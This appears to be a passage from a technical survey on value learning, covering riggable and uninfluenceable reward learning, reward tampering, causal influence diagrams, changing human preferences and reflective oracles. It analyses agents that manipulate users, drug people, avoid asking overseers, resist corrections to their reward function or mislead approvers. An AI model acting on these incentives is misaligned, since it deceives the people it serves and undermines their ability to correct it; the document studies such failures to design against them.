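The utility function still has to come from somewhere. Dewey's agent can begin with a probability distribution over utility functions $U$, supplied by its designers, and update it on its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

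The inner sum scores each possible future using the utility functions the agent would believe in if that future came about. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings you a sandwich either at work or at home. The right utility function depends on where you are, so the drone should find out where you are.

But the drone may also be able to change where you are. Suppose you are at work, where a delivery is worth 6 because the flight is long, and a delivery to your home would be worth 9. The drone could send you home with a false report of a burst pipe. It would then believe, correctly, that you want the sandwich at home, so if its utility functions don't penalize the false alarm, the formula gives this plan a score of 9. The drone would have changed your location, which determines which utility function is right, without altering the utility functions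 themselves.

This problem is much worse when the fact in question is what a person wants. An observation-utility maximizer has a reason not to rewire itself, because it judges the change by its present utility function. But that function may give it no reason not to change what people want. It might, for example, give people the drug that Demski and Garrabrant imagine, which makes them want only the drug.

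The agent could instead judge everything by its present estimate of what people want. That removes its incentive to change them, but also its incentive to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is equally unsure whether cakes or deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it judges its future actions by its present values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking.

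If the agent judges each future by the values it would hold in that future, as in Dewey's formula, asking is worth 2, so it asks. But suppose the agent can already predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, since it will bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay split until it hears the answer. So the agent avoids asking and causes three deaths, even though it predicts the programmers would tell it that deaths are bad.

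### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The agent in that example can predict how its values will change but has not changed them yet. Armstrong and colleagues analyse this kind of failure in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, which concerns agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

In this formalism, an environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each action, and the agent has a prior $\xi$ over environments. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h_n$. This definition includes any rule that takes what has happened and returns what the agent should value, whether or not the rule corresponds to anything real.

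A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent should expect to end up with,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any partial history $h_m$. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some distribution $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ over reward functions for each environment such that

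$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in. Every such process is unriggable, because the agent's beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence.

The main example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor gives 1 under the doctor reward function. The child's prior determines what kind of learning process this is:

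| What the child believes beforehand | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is one fact to discover, and the child can learn it from either of them. If they disagree and the child knows this, it can determine its own career through its choice of which parent to ask.

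When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, either parent will say "banker" half the time, so the child cannot shift the average by choosing whom to ask. But the choice can still change the answer. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain that banker is the right career if it asks the mother, and that doctor is if it asks the father. If each answer revealed a fact about the environment, banker and doctor would both have to be the one right career for the same family, which is impossible.

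The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only its beliefs about its parents change. Whether a way of learning values is riggable therefore depends on both the learning rule and the agent's model of the world, which includes the people it learns from.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that its parents disagree, and that asking the mother reduces its reward by 1 whichever career is right. It still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process produces this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its reward functions if and only if it is riggable.

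### Why an unriggable process can still fail

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. In another example, an agent will play white at chess if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. Its designers want it to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its reward function, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has an even chance of ending up with a reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its reward because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

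The reversal leaves the probability of each reward function unchanged, but changes which reward function goes with which side. Armstrong found the same problem in his 2015 paper. Suppose the agent that is unsure about cakes and deaths can make three of whichever is easy to make but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. If it hears nothing about morality, it makes three of the easy thing and expects a reward of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it makes one of the hard thing and gets a reward of 1. So it avoids the source, even though listening would leave the average probability that cakes are good at one half.

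To rule this out, Armstrong requires that for every action $a$, every utility function $u$ and every fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h),$$

where $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is correct. An agent that meets this condition cannot expect to shift its values in either direction, even given some fact about the world. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and thought that the condition might be too strong to be useful. Still, it shows that checking beliefs about values separately from beliefs about the world is not enough. In the chess example, the fault is entirely in the relation between them.

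Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

This is less reassuring than it may sound, because it applies to the chess agent too. The proof's construction requires environments in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent reverses its reward. If the coin would land heads without the reversal and tails with it, the "right" reward function is one and a half times the reward for a white victory minus half the reward for a black one. If the coin would land the same way regardless, it is the average of the two rewards.

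In the strange set of environments, the agent's reward settings affect a coin, which nobody believes. But this set predicts exactly the same observations as the ordinary one, because each game reveals only one of the two outcomes. The theorem therefore shows that the agents behave equivalently, but it does not make the chess agent's behaviour acceptable. A designer who wants uninfluenceable learning to be a meaningful requirement must also restrict which environments the agent considers possible.

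### What the agents did in a grid world

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a grid of twelve squares. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is just north of the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until an agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

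The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. A second agent, called counterfactual, takes the right career to be the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it does. Both agents used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, with 1,000 runs in each setting. The true scores in the table count the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
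|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent knows in advance when the mother would say "banker", but its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it walks five steps to collect money that was one step away. When both parents would say "doctor", it knows that too, and avoids asking them so that it can keep giving the money half the value it would have if the answer were "banker". When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer, and he disagrees with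 the mother half the time.

The gap between 2.45 and 5.0 depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father were right, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The pointless walk and the refusal to ask are better evidence against the standard agent, because the walk wastes 0.4 whichever career is right and the agent refuses to ask when both parents would give the same answer.

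### What the person would have wanted without the agent

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain using a reward written on a note in an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward they wrote an hour ago, the agent cannot influence what it is learning about. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write that reward itself. The repair is to tell it to maximise the reward they would have written in the next hour if they had not turned it on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the designers would have written if they had left it off.

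Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and define

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, even a badly riggable one, because $\pi$ stays the same whatever the agent does.

Alexei, the video game player, could apply the formula easily by calculating what would have happened if he had pressed nothing, but this is much harder for an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that models itself as part of the world and already knows what it will do cannot evaluate the alternatives by ordinary conditional probability, because they have probability zero and conditioning on them means dividing zero by zero. A running agent knows that somebody turned it on, so it faces the same difficulty in calculating what would have happened if nobody had.

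The agent therefore needs a causal model in which it can change that one fact and work out the consequences, and somebody has to decide exactly what to change. The designers might lose faith in the project and never press the switch, or they might press it and the power might fail, and they would write different notes in each case. There may also be other copies of the agent. If a person's employer, friends and newspaper all use the same system, turning off only that person's copy would leave most of the system's influence on them in place.

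The repaired agent must then predict what the person would have wanted without its influence. Suppose it has advised someone for ten years, and on its advice they moved to another city, where they met their partner and had a child, who is now seven. Without the agent, that child would not exist, so the agent is supposed to act on the wishes of someone who never had the child. The longer the agent has been running, the less this hypothetical person resembles the real person it can ask.

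But the repair has an advantage when the agent knows about an influence and can avoid it. If a person has been drugged, the agent only has to work out what they would have requested without the drug, not whether their actual request is a mistake. A clinical trial with an untreated group can help with that. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that the agent can learn the counterfactual reward if it comes from stable, learnable causes that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

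If the agent has already given the drug, though, it must infer from the request it heard what the person would have requested without the drug. To do that, it has to know how the drug changes requests, which is the same shared fact that a good mistake model needed.

Uninfluenceable learning also makes the agent harder to correct. If people notice a flaw in their instructions only after seeing the agent carry them out, the agent may ignore their correction because they would not have made it if the agent had been off. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

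### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues compare such designs using causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decisions, the utilities it is trying to maximise and other relevant variables. Arrows between nodes represent causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to one of its utilities. Even then, the agent may not have the goal, because the influence along the path could be zero.

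The running example is an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and standing on certain squares changes it directly.

| What the agent maximises | What it does | What it may still want to influence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Rewards itself for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both | The reward function |
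| Its present reward function, while planning for the possibility that it will change | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The reward function, to keep it as it is |
| Its present reward function, while planning as if it would never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Nothing about the reward function |
| A fixed but hidden reward function that it learns about from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | The user's data, to make them more informative |
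| The reward function the user would have produced under a default policy | Predicts that this would favour diamonds, and collects them | The actual reward function, to make it more informative about the counterfactual one |

An incentive to get better information is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change lacks this incentive, but it also doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted.

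Armstrong's 2015 paper describes another way to make an agent indifferent to changes in its values, by compensating it for them. If the agent expects a utility of 5 from keeping its present utility function and 8 from switching to a new one, it subtracts 3 when it switches, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it may not protect the mechanism that updates its values.

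The results from the diagrams depend on which arrows are missing, which is a problem when the agent learns its values from a person. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function, or the user's data, is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable for a number stored in the agent's memory, but people act on what they want. If an agent persuades its user to want more computers, the user may buy some, and this gives the agent a reason for persuasion that the diagram leaves out.

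Everitt and colleagues make another assumption that is very close to the product prior. They represent uncertainty about how the world works by adding a node for the unknown dynamics. For agents that maximise their present reward function and plan for changes to it, they require that no arrow connect this node and the reward function, and that the two have no common ancestor. For agents that learn a hidden reward function, they also rule out an arrow from the dynamics to the user's data. The drug that makes people ask for more of it breaks this rule, because one unknown fact determines both what the drug does and what a drugged user says. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may often fail and recommend judging each case separately.

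An agent that learns a hidden reward function still needs its designer to supply a model of human mistakes, and the usual Boltzmann model does not describe data that the agent has corrupted.

### Feedback from elsewhere, and planning one step at a time

Decoupled feedback, an idea Demski and Garrabrant take from a 2017 paper by Everitt and others, reduces the problem of corrupted data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good a state is from feedback it receives in that state, so a state that corrupts the feedback can look excellent. With decoupled feedback, the agent learns about each state from feedback it receives in other states. For example, it could ask sober people what they think of being drugged.

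This works as long as enough of the other states are sound. But drugged people can also give feedback about sobriety, so the agent still has to know whose opinion is corrupt. If the agent changes someone permanently, it can no longer reach any state in which that person would give the original answer. People may also know too little to judge a state they have never been in.

*MONA* (2025) applies causal influence diagrams to an agent that optimises one step at a time, guided by approval that takes longer-term consequences into account. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The agent in *MONA* provably has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. It therefore has no reason to spend several steps preparing someone to approve of something bad. But since it still has an incentive to control the present approval,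 it may have a reason to mislead the person who gives it, if it can do so in a single step.

### When the person's values really do change

Most of these methods look for one reward function that the agent's actions leave alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what an agent should do if there isn't one. They give the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let it change along with the rest of the world:

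$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

A single function now describes the agent's effects on both the environment and the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the person can evaluate the same events differently in different states.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values each showing at −100, including any that would happen after he became a believer. As a believer, he would value each showing at 100, including any that would happen after he stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of values, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

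Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time. It gets −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, so converting him pays as soon as it plans three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others, and find problems with all of them:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
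| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people develop better values than they would have reached alone |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be unable to do anything |
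| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system offers clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often, doing nothing is the only option |

Evaluating outcomes by how the person would have developed without the system is close to the counterfactual repair. Carroll and colleagues illustrate a gap in this approach with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10.

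Without the assistant, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet. An assistant that serves this wish therefore makes him one, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. The assistant changes Derek as part of getting what it already believes he wants, without manipulating what it learns. Uninfluenceable learning removes the incentive to change people to reach a convenient conclusion, but an agent may still have other reasons to change them.

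Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help either. It prevents slow forms of influence, but it can also make the system overlook later harms. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues find no horizon that removes every incentive to influence people.

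The most cautious of the eight objectives lets the system act only when every version of the person would be at least as well off as if it did nothing. The system must then choose an option that no other permitted option improves on for everyone. This allows influence that all versions welcome. In Bob's case, it allows nothing, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to reconsider building the system. The rule also requires a clear definition of doing nothing, which was also a difficulty for the counterfactual repair.

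### Which influence is legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every possible cognitive state and exactly how its actions affect them. Even then, the two Bobs still disagree, so more accurate learning alone would not resolve their disagreement.

The mathematics does not settle it either, because the same reward functions can fit cases that call for opposite answers. Suppose Bob is afraid of water, and an assistant keeps signing him up for swimming lessons. He hates the first one and would refuse them all if he could. Later he loves swimming and is glad the assistant persisted. Most people would worry much less about this than about the conspiracy theories, although the reward functions could be identical.

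Asking Bob for his approval does not distinguish the cases, because he rejects both changes beforehand and endorses both afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people's agency or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose protecting people's long-term control over their lives as a separate objective. They argue that a system trained to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, even if it is truthful and never coerces anyone. In their simulations, AI systems could change people's values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest hard limits on how much a system may affect values. It would be easier to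 check whether a system stays within such limits than to judge whether its influence is legitimate, but the limits would restrict good influences, such as the swimming lessons, as much as bad ones, such as the conspiracy theories.

The cause of a change seems to matter more than its size. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A learner could give more weight to someone's later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, but it should treat the differences as noise if the answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these methods, the learner must know what caused the change, which it may not be able to tell from the answers alone.

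A theory of legitimate influence would therefore identify which changes in values count as errors, much as a mistake model identifies which choices do. Like a mistake model, it would need normative assumptions as well as facts. For example, designers might decide that changes in response to evidence are legitimate, but that changes produced by exhaustion, addiction or endless repetition are not.

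Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate the ways a system changes them, though their current formalism cannot express such evaluations directly. Bob could then tell the system that he is willing to be persuaded by good arguments but not worn down by repetition. To respect this, the system would have to predict both whether a message will change Bob's mind and how. How a message changes his mind is a fact about both his reasoning and the effects of the system's own actions.

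## When the human and the agent predict each other

People adjust their behaviour to what they expect an agent to do, and this connects the agent's beliefs about people to its beliefs about the world, even if the agent never influences anybody. Suppose someone wants a 500-word summary from an assistant that tends to write 25 per cent more than people ask for, so they ask for 400 words. An agent that takes the request literally will conclude that they want 400. To work out that they want 500, it has to know what they expect of it. A correct model of this person therefore contains a model of the agent, and the agent's model of the world has to contain both the person and the agent's own behaviour.

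The summary can't have caused the request, because the request came first. The person may never have used this agent and might instead have read a review or used another copy. The request and the summary are related because both depend on the agent's policy, which the person is predicting and the agent is about to carry out.

Someone who wants $L$ words and expects the agent to deliver $k$ times the number requested asks for $L/k$. An agent that knows this multiplies the request by $k$ and delivers $L$. This works for every value of $k$, as long as both sides use the same one. If a new version of the assistant takes requests literally while its users still expect $k = 1.25$, a user who wants 500 words asks for 400 and gets 400. The relation between a request and what the person wants therefore depends on a fact about the agent. A product prior excludes this dependence from the start, because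 it puts the agent's behaviour in the world model and the meaning of people's requests in the human model.

Teaching has the same structure. In the game with paperclips and staples, the human makes one of each because she expects the robot to draw the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute both players' strategies together, so each player can rely on the other's, but outside such a game each has to guess the other's strategy.

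### Predictions without end

The direct way to predict another agent is to run its program. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why this fails if everyone does it: the first player simulates the second, who is simulating the first, and so on forever. They mention a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini has to guess which of two cups his opponent Westley has poisoned. He reasons about what Westley would expect him to think, then about what Westley would expect him to make of that. (Westley has in fact poisoned both, a possibility outside Vizzini's hypothesis space.)

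Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. But this doesn't explain why the players would expect one particular equilibrium. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer let the players learn. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best response. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives some weight to how the others actually play, then their forecasts converge to the truth and their play approaches an equilibrium.

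This condition is easy to meet with a short list of strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players repeat the game forever. Each thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until either player defects, and will defect from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 20 may do best to start in round 19. After any defection, the best response is to keep defecting. Both responses are among the strategies each player thinks the other might use, so their beliefs about each other can be correct.

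Lengthening the list of strategies that each player considers possible tends to fail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a case where player 1's best response is missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, so player 2's best response may change to something player 1 hasn't considered. Adding that strategy to player 1's list may change player 1's best response, and so on. Listing every possible strategy doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

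AIXI has the same problem, since its hypothesis space excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. Roughly speaking, AIXI's choices depend on which of two actions has the higher expected reward, and such estimates may never settle that question. A person who could predict AIXI's action in every situation, and acted on those predictions, would put the same uncomputable function into AIXI's world.

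### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective* oracles in 2015, the year before Taylor and Christiano argued with Armstrong about heroin. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. If every program outputs either 0 or 1, it works as follows:

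1. Programs can toss coins, so their output may be random. They can also put questions to the oracle.
2. Each question names a program, an input and a threshold $p$, and asks whether the program will output 1 with a probability above $p$.
3. If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes. If it is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
4. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.
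5. If the program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle's answers divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in some consistent way.

The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

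A program can use the oracle to find any probability it needs. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then checks 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries are enough to find the probability to within a thousandth. The program never has to run the program it is querying about, so the regress doesn't start.

Suppose Westley asks whether the probability that Vizzini will take the left cup is above one half. He poisons the left cup if the answer is yes and the right cup if it is no. Vizzini asks whether the probability that the left cup is poisoned is above one half, and takes the right cup if the answer is yes and the left cup if it is no. If Vizzini were more likely to take the left cup, Westley would be certain to poison it, and Vizzini would then take the right one. The reverse would happen if Vizzini were more likely to take the right cup. The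 answers are consistent only if each man chooses the left cup with a probability of exactly one half. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, although neither player set out to randomise.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any given time. Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the problem that Kalai and Lehrer left open. They take the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy and a best response to any reasonable prior over the class itself. Bayesian players from this class who repeat a known game forever converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.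 Players who don't know the game still converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts on it for a while, and then draws again.

The players must all consult the same oracle, however, because more than one can be consistent. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, and each goes to the first if the oracle gives the other more than an even chance of going there. An oracle that sends both friends to the first café is consistent, and so is one that sends both to the second. If the friends consulted different oracles, each could be certain of meeting the other and both could be wrong. Sharing an oracle gives them a convention, as agreeing on a value of $k$ does for the summary. A person and an assistant have no such oracle, so they have to develop conventions through experience.

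### Predicting one's own actions

Ordinary AIXI does not predict its own actions. The obvious way to make it an embedded agent is to have it treat actions and percepts (its observations and rewards) as a single sequence, and predict all of it with the usual preference for short programs. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but hadn't analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this approach in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

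Perhaps the simplest test environment is one in which every percept copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI handles this easily. However long the interaction goes on, it gives the correct sequence of percepts a probability above some fixed positive level. For joint AIXI, that probability shrinks to zero on at least one sequence of actions, even though a human would notice the pattern almost immediately.

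This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce the sequence that makes it fail. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because the agent's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They also show that rescaling the agent's predictions to sum to one fixes the failure in deterministic environments. Whether this also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

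The paper also writes out the dualistic alternative, which gives the agent's policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ separate priors:

$$P(\pi, \nu) = 2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for each. This is a product prior, with the agent in place of the human. Self-AIXI, an earlier design that predicts its own actions, makes this assumption.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which can represent worlds that contain agents like itself because it has access to a reflective oracle. They consider its most serious limitation to be that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about agents that improve themselves.

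Predicting one's own actions creates a further difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either \$5 or \$10, and cares only about money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the \$5 if it finds a proof that the \$10 would bring less. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing". It would then take the \$5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the \$5.

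### Hypotheses about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google, builds an embedded agent without a product prior. Each of its hypotheses is a universe $\lambda$, which gives a probability to every possible history of actions and percepts. With $x$ for the history so far, $\lambda(a \mid x)$ is the part of the universe that produces the agent's actions, and $\lambda(e \mid x, a)$ is the part that produces its percepts, including the effects of any other agents. The agent averages over universes to get a single prediction $\rho$. When it acts, it updates on its own action:

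$$P(\lambda \mid x, a) = P(\lambda \mid x)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid x)}{\rho(a \mid x)}.$$

After acting, the agent gives more weight to universes in which its action was likely. Each universe also describes everything outside the agent, so the action can change what the agent expects from the rest of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent, by contrast, updates its beliefs about the environment only on its percepts.

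The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. The paper's version pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent starts with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

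If the agent cooperates, the other agent does the same with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. Defecting is worth $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$, so the agent cooperates. A product prior with the same separate probabilities assigns probability 0.25 to every cell, which makes cooperating worth 1 and defecting worth 2.

The paper gives two reasons to expect such similarities. Agents may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built on the same base model. They may also arrive independently at the same solution to a similar problem. In both cases the similarities have a common cause, and an agent uncertain about that cause should treat its own behaviour as information about the other agent.

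To avoid dividing by zero, the agent has to give every possible history a nonzero probability. One way is to include among its hypotheses a universe in which everything happens at random. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead puts the agent's policy under Knightian uncertainty.) Giving every history some probability makes every action's value well defined, but not necessarily sensible. An agent that is almost certain it will take the \$10 has to estimate the value of taking the \$5 from hypotheses it considers very unlikely.

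The agent also needs a grain of truth about universes that contain agents like itself. Reflective oracles can provide it. The paper constructs a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about the average prediction $\rho$ itself and doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never finish. But all the agents must then share a prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can only approximate the best plan.

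### A simplicity prior is never a product

For a universe $\lambda$ that combines a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, the paper defines the degree of structural similarity as

$$S(\lambda) = \log \frac{P(\lambda)}{P(\pi)\,P(\nu)}.$$

This compares the probability of the combination with what it would be if the policy and the environment were independent. In the table above, with logarithms to base 2, $S$ is 0.68 bits when the agents act alike and −1.32 bits when they don't. The probability-weighted average, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between $\pi$ and $\nu$, which is how much you would expect to learn about one from learning the other. It is zero if the prior is a product and positive otherwise. If it is zero, an embedded agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

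The paper's main theorem is about the Solomonoff prior, which weights every program $M$ for a universe by $2^{-K(M)}$ and so favours simple universes. This prior is never a product of separate priors over policies and environments, because the mutual information between policy and environment is always positive, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity. The structural similarity between a policy and an environment also has no upper bound.

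The reason is that a shared part needs describing only once. Suppose the agent's policy and its environment both depend on the same routine, which takes 1,000 bits to describe, and on little else. Describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but a program for the whole universe can use the routine twice and takes only about 1,000. The simplicity prior therefore gives this policy and environment together roughly $2^{1000}$ times the probability that a product prior would. This is the main idea of the proof, which must also account for the many other programs that produce the same universe. The paper extends the result to any shared routines that could in principle be recovered by observing how the policy and the environment each behave.

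An agent with such a prior may also learn faster. Its total expected prediction error in a universe $\lambda$ is at most $-\log P(\lambda)$, compared with $-\log P(\pi)P(\nu)$ for a product prior with the same separate probabilities. The difference is $S(\lambda)$. These are only upper limits, though, and some strongly coupled priors make the same predictions as their product counterparts. The paper also proves that the coupled prior never does worse on average, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the average weights universes by the coupled prior itself.

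### What this means for the product prior

The paper is about multi-agent learning in general, not value learning. Its theorem concerns the split between an agent and everything else, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who the agent is, so it also applies to the split that the product prior in value learning makes between a person and everything else. Let $\pi$ be the person's policy, where the actions are what they do and the percepts are what they perceive, and let $\nu$ be the rest of the world, including the AI. The theorem then implies that a simplicity prior over universes links the person's policy to the world around them.

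One more step connects this to the human model $h$. If $h$ includes the person's wants, beliefs and mistake model, it determines their policy. It must then carry at least as much information about the world as the policy does:

$$I(h;\nu) \;\ge\; I(\pi;\nu) \;>\; 0.$$

A learner with this prior therefore can't have $P(h, \nu) = P(h)\,P(\nu)$. This is the closest result we have to a theorem against the product prior. It assumes only a preference for simple universes, whereas the earlier argument about drugs and brains relied on particular facts that the two models share.

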